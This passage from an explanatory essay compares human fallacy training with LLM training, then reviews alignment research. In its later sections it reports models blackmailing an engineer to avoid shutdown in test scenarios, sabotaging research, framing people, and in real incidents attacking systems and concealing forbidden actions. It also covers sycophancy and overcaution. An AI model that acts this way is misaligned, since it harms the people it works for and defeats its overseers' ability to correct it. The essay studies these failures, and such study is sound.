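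Correctness mattered more on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Gemma-2-2B solved 36 percent of the puzzles after training on right solutions and 16 percent after training on wrong ones. A method that nearly reaches the target isn't much use in this puzzle, so the model probably had less to learn from the wrong solutions.

Deliberate errors did similar damage in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026). The researchers sorted the mistakes of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, into six types, such as multiplying instead of dividing or skipping a step. They then used a program to corrupt correct GSM8K solutions with these errors, making both the reasoning and the final answer wrong, only the reasoning wrong, or only the answer wrong. With two tries per problem, OLMo solved 43.6 percent of problems after training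 on the original solutions and an average of 13.8 percent when every training example was corrupted.

Misra and colleagues then trained the models by reinforcement learning with correct answers, and nearly all of the difference vanished, with accuracy ending at about 60 percent however bad the earlier examples had been. One model that started from eight three-line examples of false addition, such as 655 + 115 = 26, reached 69.3 percent, compared with 35.0 percent for reinforcement learning with no examples. The false sums could not have taught the model arithmetic, so they must have helped by showing it how to lay out an answer. This recovery depended on an automatic check of each answer, and it doesn't show that the effects of examples of bad conduct, which can do wider damage, are equally easy to undo.

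### Learning from penalties alone

Reinforcement learning can instead use wrong solutions to make the model less likely to write them again. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. The model tried each of 7,500 mathematics problems eight times per round, and the training penalized every wrong answer and ignored every right one. The last column shows how many problems the model solved at least once in 256 tries.

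| Training | One try | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Both, by a standard method (PPO) | 76.6% | 96.3% |

Penalizing the model's wrong answers produced almost the full gain by itself, although the training didn't identify the errors or supply correct answers.

This is possible because penalizing one answer raises the scores of the others, and raises the most probable ones most. Suppose Alice has three apples, buys two and gives one away, and the model is about to write how many she has left. It gives "5" a probability of 0.5, the correct "4" a probability of 0.4 and "3" a probability of 0.1. If it writes "5," the penalty lowers the score of "5" in proportion to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.25. It raises the score of every other option in proportion to 0.5 times that option's own probability, which is 0.20 for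 "4" and 0.05 for "3." The correct answer gains most because it was the model's second choice. A reward raises the score of the answer the model has just given and lowers the scores of all the others, including other good ones, which is why training on rewards alone left the model with fewer ways to solve a problem.

A penalty can therefore only bring out abilities the model already partly has. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) tested this by using penalties on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. In mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B was already fairly strong, penalties alone raised its score on MATH-500 from 40.8 to 68.7 percent, close to the 70.3 percent it reached with rewards alone. On a set of logic puzzles, its score stayed at 1.5 percent after training with penalties but rose to 24.8 percent with rewards alone. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern on the puzzles, falling from 0.8 percent to zero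 with penalties and rising to 13.0 percent with rewards.

Zhu and colleagues mention two other limits. They worked mainly with Qwen models, which are unusually strong in mathematics, and performance declined after hundreds of updates of training with penalties. Adding rewards at a tenth of the usual strength prevented the decline and raised the score on a single try to 76.6 percent.

Later work has tried to choose better mistakes to penalize. For problems on which every attempt failed, the method in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) gives the largest penalties where the model still had plausible alternatives. The apple example supports this choice. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) deals with problems that the model always solves, which leave no mistakes to penalize. Changing only the final answer of a correct solution wasn't enough, and the researchers prefer to have the model write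 a whole wrong solution. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, and cites evidence that near misses teach more than random errors.

These results partly support the practice view. Feedback that only marks an answer as wrong, without naming or explaining the error, can greatly improve reasoning if the learner already has a fair idea of the right answer. The people in Motz and colleagues' study got the same kind of feedback, but they could also consult definitions. A model that solves almost none of the logic puzzles has no comparable help. An explanation might help it, but none of these studies added one.

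## Whether learners become more accurate or only more suspicious

Many of the lessons described so far were judged by how many errors the learner caught. A learner can catch more errors by objecting more often, without reasoning any better. Only a test that includes sound arguments will reveal this.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

A hit is judging a faulty argument faulty, and a false alarm is judging a sound one faulty. Suppose a student judges 100 faulty and 100 sound arguments before a course on fallacies, and another 200 afterward.

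| | Hits | False alarms | Correct verdicts out of 200 | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 80% | 20% | 160 | 1.68 |
| After the course | 90% | 40% | 150 | 1.53 |

On a test made only of faulty arguments, a learner's score could rise from 80 to 90 percent even though she had become slightly worse at telling good arguments from bad ones.

The last column is sensitivity, written *d*′ and pronounced "d-prime," which measures how well someone separates the two kinds of argument:

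*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50 percent into 0, 80 percent into 0.84 and 20 percent into −0.84. Before the course, *d*′ is 0.84 + 0.84, or 1.68. Afterward it is 1.28 + 0.25, or 1.53. If a person objects to sound arguments as often as to faulty ones, her *d*′ is zero, no matter how many errors she catches.

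The formula is based on the idea that every argument seems suspicious to the student to some degree, and that she objects when her suspicion passes a threshold. A good lesson makes faulty arguments seem more suspicious than sound ones, while a bad lesson only lowers her threshold, which increases both hits and false alarms. Psychologists call a shift in the threshold a change in response bias.

False alarms matter more when most of what people read is sound. If only 100 of 1,000 arguments are faulty, our student would object to 260 before the course, 80 of them faulty, and to 450 after it, 90 of them faulty. The share of her objections that are correct would fall from 31 percent to 20 percent.

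Extra suspicion can still be useful. An engineer checking a bridge may accept many false alarms to avoid one miss. But her boss can make her more suspicious by telling her to be stricter, without teaching her anything about reasoning.

### Two sound arguments in Bishop's test

The two sound arguments in Bishop's end-of-course test were repaired versions of faulty arguments in the same test. One pair concerns Moldova's anti-crime law. The repaired version adds that crime fell by only 1 percent in similar countries without such a law, compared with 3 percent in Moldova. The other pair concerns a contract that would lose $50,000. The loss alone is a weak reason not to sign, because every alternative might be worse. The repaired version adds that the best alternative would make a large profit.

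The table gives the average ratings that Bishop and colleagues report. Ratings go up to 7, and a higher rating means a stronger reason to accept the conclusion.

| Argument | Trained, start and end of course | Untrained, start and end of course |
|---|---|---|
| Crime law, no comparison | 4.3 and 2.7 | 4.5 and 4.7 |
| Crime law, with comparison | 4.2 and 4.0 | 4.2 and 4.2 |
| Contract, no alternative given | 5.4 and 2.2 | 5.4 and 5.7 |
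| Contract, better alternative given | 6.1 and 5.9 | 6.2 and 6.1 |

The trained students' ratings of the two sound arguments fell by about 0.2 points each, not a reliable change compared with the other students (*p* = .13 and .41), while their ratings of the faulty versions fell by 1.6 and 3.1 points. The untrained students did not rate the crime law argument any higher when it came with a comparison, so they apparently missed what the comparison added. The trained students saw the difference after the course, which is good evidence that they had become more accurate.

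The results were less clear 16 months later, when the students answered new questions. On a sound argument about a ban on certain cooking oils, the two groups did not differ reliably in how their ratings had changed. The other sound argument was that Ecuador should adopt a health plan that costs the same as the alternatives and has far better results. Trained students rated it 5.6 on average and untrained students 6.3, and here the groups' ratings had changed differently over the three tests (*p* = .02).

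Bishop and colleagues suggest that the course may have made some students too skeptical, or that it may have taught them a healthy reluctance to be very sure of anything. The second explanation seems plausible for the crime law, since a difference of two percentage points between countries is not overwhelming evidence. It seems less plausible for the health plan, where there is less obvious reason for doubt.

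But the shift may also be due to chance. Only 28 trained students answered the last survey, and this was one of four such comparisons. Before the course began, those 28 had rated the sound contract argument a little lower than the other students did, then rated it higher at the end. They still rated the case for the health plan as strong, at 5.6.

The bigger weakness is that the test had only two sound arguments, and both plainly included what the rule told students to look for. A student who had simply learned to accept any argument with a comparison would have passed. Adding an unsound argument that compared Moldova with a country at war would have revealed this mistake.

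### A fallacy lesson and the news

Fallacy lessons might also make people distrust things that aren't arguments, such as news reports. Hruschka and Appel, in *Learning about informal fallacies and the detection of fake news* (2023), randomly assigned 116 German undergraduates to one of two lessons of about half an hour. One lesson explained five fallacies, including false cause and the slippery slope, with examples and questions to ask about each. The other covered fake news and how to recognize it.

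A week later, the fallacy group was much better at spotting and explaining fallacies, by 1.07 standard deviations. The test included three sound arguments as filler, but only the faulty ones were scored. Suspicion alone would therefore have raised the part of the score for spotting fallacies, but not the part for explaining them.

The students then rated the accuracy of six real and six fake news stories. The two groups were about equally good at telling real stories from fake ones, but the fallacy group trusted the news slightly more overall, averaging about 4.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 for the fake news group. Hruschka and Appel suggest that teaching fallacies may avoid the general distrust that lessons on fake news can cause.

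That may be right, but the study had no untaught group. The fake news lesson may have made students more suspicious while the fallacy lesson did nothing, or both may have made them more suspicious by different amounts. We also can't tell whether either lesson improved anyone's judgment of news.

Students who did better on the fallacy test also tended to tell real news from fake more accurately, mainly because they rated real news higher. They rated fake news only slightly lower, and that difference could be chance. So people who are good at spotting fallacies don't seem to distrust everything. This is a correlation, though, and the same students may just have been better informed.

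### Games that teach manipulation techniques

The largest body of evidence on false alarms comes from games about misinformation. In *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes, players run a fake news operation and try to gain followers without losing credibility. They earn a badge for each of six techniques, such as impersonating people, using emotional language and spreading conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* is a shorter game about COVID-19. The games resemble a lesson on named fallacies because players learn what the techniques are called and what they look like, although the techniques are tricks of persuasion and not quite errors of reasoning.

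The researchers who developed the games concluded that they work because players rated fake news as less reliable afterward. Some of their studies left ratings of true news out of the main analysis. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalyzed data from five papers to test whether players had become better at telling true news from fake or only more suspicious of both.

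They measured skill by the "area under the curve," which suits rating scales better than *d*′ does and doesn't require impressions to follow bell curves. This area is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true story above a randomly chosen fake one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. Their measure of suspicion runs from −1 for someone who calls everything true to +1 for someone who calls everything false. The table shows three of the experiments that had a comparison group, and its scores after the game are averages over all later tests.

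| Group | Skill, before and after | Suspicion, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 96 players | 0.73 and 0.75 | 0.07 and 0.24 |
| Comparison group, 102 people | 0.70 and 0.71 | 0.03 and 0.07 |
| *Bad News*, 58 players | 0.88 and 0.88 | −0.16 and 0.14 |
| Comparison group, 60 people | 0.87 and 0.86 | −0.21 and −0.14 |
| *Go Viral!*, 151 players | 0.86 and 0.89 | 0.05 and 0.21 |
| Comparison group, 235 people | 0.84 and 0.86 | 0.08 and 0.11 |

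Players became more suspicious in all three experiments, but hardly any better at telling true from fake. The small gain in skill among *Go Viral!* players appeared only in a follow-up test with new headlines. People who had played *Tetris* also did better on that test, so the new headlines were probably easier.

The largest study, with 13,564 players of *Bad News*, did find a gain in skill, from 0.88 to 0.91. But it used only two true stories, both about major news events that many players would have recognized. It also had no comparison group.

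The games' researchers have replied in two ways. First, they changed the training. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that the games may affect how people judge real news, and added exercises with feedback after the game. In one of their experiments, with 2,558 people, those who did the exercises got better at telling true news from fake by only 0.06 standard deviations, while those who only played the game did not improve. The exercises also seem to have roughly halved the increase in suspicion.

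Second, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) pooled more data in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, combining 33 experiments with 37,025 people in total. They found that both games and short videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. Their co-author Sander van der Linden also worked on the original studies of *Bad News*.

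This is far more data than Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had, and the psychologist Tom Stafford says it moved him back toward thinking the training works. But in *Helping people spot misinformation*, he points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended group of researchers. If their fake stories share some obvious and unrealistic sign of being fake, people could learn to spot that sign in every experiment, and more experiments wouldn't reveal the problem. He also cites an independent 2024 study in which people became more skeptical but no better at telling real stories from fake ones.

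Later trials haven't settled the dispute. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* (2025) reports three randomized trials with 2,326 people, in which a game about vaccines made players better at distinguishing misinformation from other content. Playing a character who fights misinformation worked better than playing one who spreads it, as *Bad News* players do.

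*Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) challenges an Indian study of 1,002 people that found an unusually large gain in skill after *Bad News* (0.45 standard deviations). Everyone in that study saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues swapped the order of the sets for half of their 150 Indian participants. Skill barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.72, and suspicion didn't reliably change either. Their trial was too small to detect a very small benefit, and like the original it used only two true headlines per test and had no comparison group.

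It seems likely that some of this training improves judgment a little, but that *Bad News* by itself mostly doesn't. Seabrooke and colleagues suggest this is because the game teaches players almost nothing about recognizing true news, and because some of its warning signs are also common in true news. Reputable newspapers printed highly polarized coverage of COVID-19, for example, so a player who has learned to distrust polarizing language will distrust some good reporting. Bishop's causal rule is more useful in this respect because it teaches students what a bad argument is missing and a good one can supply.

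### Models that called valid sentences fallacious

Language models can have a more extreme form of the same problem. Before fine-tuning models on their fallacy course, Li and colleagues tested six models on 654 logically valid sentences.

| Model | Valid sentences judged valid | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6 of 654 | 99.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 13 of 654 | 98.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 52 of 654 | 92.0% |
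| Vicuna-13B | 174 of 654 | 73.4% |
| ChatGPT | 248 of 654 | 62.1% |
| GPT-4 | 625 of 654 | 4.4% |

Li and colleagues also gave the models 804 fallacious sentences and published their overall accuracy, which can be used to estimate how many fallacies each model identified. Llama-2-13B identified about 800 of the 804, and GPT-4 only about 634. Llama-2-13B would therefore have scored higher on a test made only of fallacies, but it labeled nearly everything a fallacy. Its *d*′ was about 0.5, compared with about 2.5 for GPT-4. ChatGPT's was about 0.2, since it labeled 68 percent of the fallacious sentences and 62 percent of the valid ones as fallacies. These estimates are rough because some of the published figures are inconsistent. For Vicuna-13B, the overall accuracy implies that it identified 70 percent of the fallacies, but the results for the separate types average 49 percent.

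Li and colleagues think the weaker models reported fallacies because of how the question was worded. One example they give asks the model to "identify if there is any logical fallacy in the sentence," which hints that there is one, as a quiz titled "Find the fallacy" would. The order of the answer options also affected every model except GPT-4, so some false alarms may reflect how a model chooses among options rather than how it judges the sentence.

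GPT-4's lead may be somewhat inflated. It wrote the fallacious sentences, and Li and colleagues chose it to write them partly because it did well on 200 sentences from the collection that supplied the valid ones. The models tested are also old, and current ones may not raise as many false alarms.

The test can't show whether the fallacy course made the models less suspicious, because Li and colleagues tested only models that hadn't taken it. They then used 500 valid sentences from the same collection as training data, but they could still have retested the models on the remaining 154.

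### Models that change right answers

A model can also replace correct answers with wrong ones when it reviews its own work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reports experiments in which models answered a question, looked for problems in the answer, and then answered again. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 95.5 to 91.5 percent after one review and to 89.0 percent after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions fell from 75.8 to 38.1 percent after one review.

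Earlier researchers had reported that language models become more accurate when they review their own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues found that some of these researchers had used the official answers to decide when the model should stop, so it never reviewed an answer that was already right. A quiz made only of faulty arguments has the same flaw. When Huang, Chen and colleagues used the official answers in this way, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9 to 84.3 percent, but the method has little practical use because it requires already having the correct answers.

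Training can reduce how often a model changes right answers to wrong ones. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) counted these changes, as well as changes from wrong to right, on problems from the MATH collection.

| Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash | First answer | Second answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
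| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| After training | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

After training, the model corrected only slightly more mistakes when reviewing answers, but it changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones. Nearly all of its improvement came from this drop in wrong changes, so a study that reported only corrected mistakes would have missed most of the benefit of training.

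The studies from 2025 and 2026 described earlier gave mixed results. The models that Wang, Yue and Chen fine-tuned on critiques still did worse when they revised their own answers, but the reasoning model in *Double-Checker* improved slightly when it could reconsider, even before Xu and colleagues trained it to write critiques. Asking a model to reconsider therefore no longer always lowers its accuracy.

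In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), the checker's corrections helped more than any false alarms hurt. But in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), verified corrections sometimes made models less accurate. These studies mostly used small open models, so we can learn little from them about how often the strongest current models change a right answer to a wrong one.

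### What a fair test must include

For students, a fair test needs many sound arguments and many faulty ones, in the same format and on the same subjects. Some of the sound ones should look like the fallacies in the lesson. If students have studied *post hoc* arguments, the test should include a sound before-and-after argument with a proper comparison and a faulty one with a worthless comparison. Researchers should report separately how often students reject faulty arguments and how often they reject sound ones. They should also compare these students with a group that had no lesson and a group that had a different one. Giving half the students the two sets of questions in reverse order would show whether one set is easier.

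Tests of avoidance need the same balance, with some cases where caution is right and others where it is wrong. Sellier and colleagues' test lacked this balance because it used only one case, about the racing team.

For models, the valid and fallacious arguments should come from the same source, so that a model can't tell them apart by style. The prompt should say that there may be no error, and the order of the options should vary. If the prompt includes a label or warning, the solution that comes with it should sometimes be correct. In the experiment where models had to correct solutions, every solution was wrong.

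When a model reviews its own answers, researchers should have it review all of them and count how many wrong answers it corrects and how many correct answers it makes wrong. They should also have a comparison model use the same amount of computation to solve each problem several times and give its most common answer, since a second attempt can help even if the model gains nothing from looking for mistakes.

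## Teaching models what misconduct is and why to avoid it

Developers want language models to avoid misconduct as well as mistakes. Alignment training aims to make a model act as its developers intend, but like a course on fallacies, it can't cover every case. A developer can train a model not to lie, blackmail or sabotage, but the model will eventually encounter an incentive for misconduct that its training data didn't cover.

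Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2025 that its own and other companies' models sometimes behaved very badly in invented scenarios, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training meant to stop this. Some only showed the model behaving well, and others also explained why it should behave that way.

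### A model that named its own misconduct

In one scenario, the model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it, with his bosses' approval, and that Kyle is having an affair. One model that chose blackmail first wrote that "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail." It called this an ethical gray area and went ahead, even though it already had the right label for what it was doing.

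Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in the training. Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' training in good behavior consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools, such as an email account. When it did have tools, they argue, it fell back on what it had picked up in its first round of training, including science fiction about AIs that behave badly. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in a related scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits this account. If they are right, the original problem was itself a failure of transfer, because good conduct in conversation didn't carry over to situations where the model had tools.

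### Practice on cases like the test

To reduce this misconduct, the researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios like those in the test, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, an AI that assesses damaged ship propellers competes with another system for all the repair work in the region, and staff emails suggest tampering with its competitor. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the unethical option, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them.

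This helped surprisingly little. The average rate of misconduct fell from 22 to 15 percent across the three parts of the test (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

The researchers then kept the same kind of scenario but had the model write new answers under instructions to think about the role of AI in the world, oppose deception, respect established rules and leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training. The model still refused in the new answers, but it explained why at greater length. In one case, it could have altered performance figures that made it look bad. It wrote that this would falsify records, and that it should raise its concern about the unfair measure through proper channels instead.

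The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4. Tokens are words or parts of words.

| Training data | Amount of text | Misconduct on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, model refuses | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Cases like the test, model refuses and discusses its ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more cases | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
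| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The model behaves well in both 30-million-token sets, so the fall from 15 to 3 percent suggests that the reasons matter. The number of examples doesn't seem to explain the fall, since the researchers got similar results after cutting each set to 8,000 transcripts. Explanations didn't help in Alazraki and colleagues' mathematics prompts, perhaps because a wrong calculation is easier to interpret than a bare refusal. A bare refusal doesn't show whether the model refused on principle or was busy with something else.

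Still, this test doesn't isolate the effect of explanation, because the extra instructions may also have made the model more open with people or more willing to defer to them, and it would have learned those habits too. A third set in which the model refused and discussed only the risks of getting caught would have helped show whether ethical reasons in particular made the difference.

However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct on a separate automated assessment that Anthropic runs, which looks for a much wider range of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released, showed a similar pattern. After Anthropic trained it on such cases, its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic trained with the broader methods described below.

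This is what the narrow-learning view predicts. It also means we can no longer learn much from the test about how the model behaves elsewhere. A teacher who drills students on last year's exam has the same problem interpreting their scores.

### Advice to someone else

The advice data looks quite different from the test, because the model only advises a user who faces a dilemma. The user has a reasonable goal, could reach it by breaking a norm or getting around someone's oversight, and asks the model what to do.

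In an example that Kutasov and colleagues picked at random, the user protects a power grid from hackers. A person must approve any automated defense that could affect more than 10 percent of the network, because an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Attackers have started to exploit the delay this causes, so the user wants to raise the limit to 20 or 25 percent. The model doesn't pick a number. It answers that people who know the grid should decide, and suggests faster approvals, with automatic responses only where the harm would be small and easy to reverse.

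Claude Sonnet 4 did as well on the test after training on 3 million tokens of such advice as it did after training on 85 million tokens of cases like the test. The version trained on advice also did better on an older version of the automated assessment than any other model in the comparison. The 85-million-token set gave reasons too, so reasons alone can't explain that advantage. The advice covered more varied situations, and the model couldn't do well on it by learning to recognize planted temptations.

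The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. After the model wrote each answer, Claude compared it with the relevant part of Anthropic's written principles and rewrote it to fit them better. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19 percent, barely better than with no training. The rewriting could have improved the answers in many ways, and Kutasov and colleagues don't isolate which ones mattered.

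The researchers began their list of dilemmas by summarizing their worry that a model might take extreme action to advance its own interests. They then had Claude choose principles relevant to that problem. The advice therefore taught roughly the right principle, but in a very different setting from the blackmail test. Good results on that test count as the third of the five levels of transfer, the same error in a new setting without a reminder. The automated assessment comes closer to the fourth level, untaught errors, because it covers kinds of misconduct that the advice wasn't written to prevent.

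Students have found it hard to go from judging other people's reasoning to improving their own. Here the model learned from other people's dilemmas and then behaved better in its own, a more impressive result than most in the student studies.

The right choice in the blackmail test is always to hold back, so a model that had only become more cautious would also pass. The same reservation applied to Sellier and colleagues' racing case. In the power grid example, the model avoids the question it was asked, which was probably wise. But a model that learned to avoid questions everywhere would be less useful, and the blackmail test wouldn't reveal the problem.

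### Documents and stories about good behavior

Anthropic describes the values and behavior it intends for Claude in a long document, *Claude's Constitution*, and acknowledges there that Claude's actual behavior may not always match. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to know whether learning the contents of this document would be enough to make a model behave better.

They had Claude write blog posts, papers, podcast transcripts and other texts that discuss the constitution, some of them critical of it. They also had it write stories about AIs that behave admirably. Many of the stories are about ordinary difficult conversations, in which the AI sets boundaries or stays calm, and the narrator describes the AI's thoughts. None of the stories was written with blackmail or the other tests in mind. The researchers trained a model on this material before it had learned to hold conversations, then trained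 it on a general set of chats.

Training on a large collection of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because the 65 percent is for blackmail only and the model was at an earlier stage of training.

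This looks like far transfer, since neither the documents nor the stories resemble the test. It is harder to say what the model learned from them. In an early experiment with stories alone, the comparison model skipped this stage of training instead of training on the same number of stories about something else, so that experiment can't show whether the subject of the stories mattered. Kutasov and colleagues think the characters' psychological health matters, but they acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work just as well.

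The researchers also checked whether the models had merely memorized the constitution. Models that remembered it better also blackmailed less, which suggests they had done more than memorize it. But the models, even Claude Opus 4.5, answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think." Similarly, a student may be able to recite a rule as the textbook's opinion without adopting it.

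The benefits lasted through further training. The researchers gave four versions of a smaller model the same reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behavior, and the versions that had trained on documents about the constitution kept their initial lead throughout. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also describes a method called Model Spec Midtraining, in which a model learns the content of such a document before alignment training, which helps that training generalize better.

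More varied training prompts also helped. The researchers added tool descriptions and more elaborate background instructions to their usual harmful requests, leaving the requests themselves unchanged. Although the tools were of no use for the requests, models trained on these versions improved faster on the blackmail test and related tests. The effect was small, but it is what the practice view would predict.

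### What still goes wrong

Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published these results, however, Lindsey (2026), another researcher at the company, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside models, has had to investigate real incidents in which Claude and other models attacked people's computer systems and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do.

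The two accounts are compatible, because a method can be the best available and still leave large gaps. Kutasov and colleagues show that some training generalizes much further than other training, but they acknowledge that a score of zero on their tests doesn't guarantee good behavior everywhere. Lindsey describes how the models behave after all of this training, including in situations the tests don't cover. Lindsey's remark is still a good reason not to treat the blackmail result as typical.

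More recent experiments show that fixing a listed problem has become fairly easy. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the researchers were AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent took one of ten failures, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and looked for training that would reduce it without making the model less capable. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. These methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained against, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

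The fixes carried over to other measures, which makes this result better than those of Anthropic's early training on cases like the test. But transfer from one test of deception to another is near transfer, and doesn't show that a model trained not to deceive will also avoid a kind of misconduct that no benchmark covers. The title's "well-characterized" is an important qualification, because the agents need a good measure of the problem before they can start.

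### Analyzing harmful answers

Before these experiments, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried teaching a model why something is wrong in *Gaining Wisdom from Setbacks*. They used Alpaca-7B, a small model with no safety training. (Neither lead author is the Chen cited for the automated researchers.) They first noticed that models were much better at explaining what was harmful in an answer than at giving a harmless answer themselves, which is another example of the gap between recognition and avoidance.

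Their method tried to use the stronger skill to improve the weaker one. They asked Alpaca for harmful answers to dangerous requests, then told it that each answer might be harmful and asked it to explain why. For training, they removed this hint, so the model had to learn to produce the same analysis without it. They mixed these analyses with ordinary examples of helpful and harmless answers. Fine-tuning on the harmful answers would have been risky, since a model can learn to imitate them.

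| Training | Harmless answers to dangerous requests |
|---|---|
| None | 52.5% |
| Good answers only | 63.0% |
| Reinforcement learning from human preferences | 64.1% |
| Good answers plus Alpaca's analyses of bad ones | 72.4% |
| Good answers plus GPT-3.5's analyses of bad ones | 74.1% |

Adding the analyses improved on good answers alone by more than nine percentage points, and the model didn't become less helpful with ordinary requests. Overcaution was a risk because every analysis concerned a harmful answer, so the model could have learned to find harm everywhere.

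But when the trained model answers a request, its prompt also reminds it to be harmless, ethical and inoffensive. By the standard of the tumor puzzle, this is success after a hint. It is also near transfer, because the test requests came from the same collection as the training requests. Wang, Yue and Chen later used critiques to apply a similar idea to mathematics. Kutasov and colleagues' advice data mostly describes what a good response would be, whereas Chen and colleagues' analyses explain what is wrong with a bad one.

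### Ignoring a misleading hint

Some transfer is possible without any explanation. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) addresses a bias in GPT-3.5. If a user suggests that the answer to a question is B, the model becomes more likely to answer B, and its reasoning for B almost never mentions the suggestion.

In training, the model first answers a question normally. The researchers then add a suggestion to the question, such as that the user thinks the answer is B, and fine-tune the model to give its original answer and reasoning anyway. They choose the suggested answer at random, so it is sometimes right, and they don't need to know the correct answers. The training data includes no comment on the suggestion, no name for the error and no explanation of why following the suggestion would be a mistake.

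They then tested the model on new subjects, using the kind of suggestion it was trained on and eight other misleading cues. For most cues, the score is how often the model gives a particular wrong answer when the cue points to it, minus how often it gives that answer with no cue. For asking "Are you sure?" and changing the order of the options, the score is how often the model changes its answer. The control model had the same amount of extra training, but without any suggestions.

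| Cue | Before training | Control | Trained to ignore suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Example in the prompt has a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Black square beside one option | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Examples in which good bets always paid off | 34% | 33% | 25% |
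| Model must explain a wrong answer attributed to it | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Prompt contains a bad argument | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of the two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |

Training reduced the effect of the suggestion by 86 percent on subjects the model hadn't practiced. It also reduced the effect of the eight untrained cues by an average of 37 percent, compared with 12 percent for the control. This is a clearer case of transfer to untaught errors than anything in the student studies, where Heijltjes found no such transfer.

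The limits of the transfer make sense if the model learned to ignore irrelevant hints, which is useful but much narrower than learning to reason well. The model got better at ignoring text that pointed to a particular answer. It was hardly better at resisting a bad argument, which it had to evaluate rather than skip. It didn't improve at all when the misleading influence was the order of the options, because there was no text to ignore. Its answers also remained as inconsistent as the control's when the researchers reworded the question itself.

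Varied practice again helped. The training used 64 paraphrases of the suggestion and put it in different places. With only one wording, the average reduction on untrained cues was 20 percent instead of 37.

All the cues in the tests pointed to wrong answers, so a model that had learned to reject them would also have scored well. But the suggestions in training were random, so training did not encourage this, and the model's accuracy on questions without cues (61.5 percent) was about the same as the control's (61.1 percent) and as accuracy before training (62.9 percent). On tasks where the model was supposed to repeat a user's mistake, however, its accuracy fell from 52.4 to 45.0 percent, so it had become a little too likely to ignore what users wrote.

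GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but other researchers have taken up the approach. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, a Google DeepMind paper by Irpan and colleagues. Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, so the approach is now used against misconduct as well as mistakes in reasoning.

### Where the comparison with students breaks down

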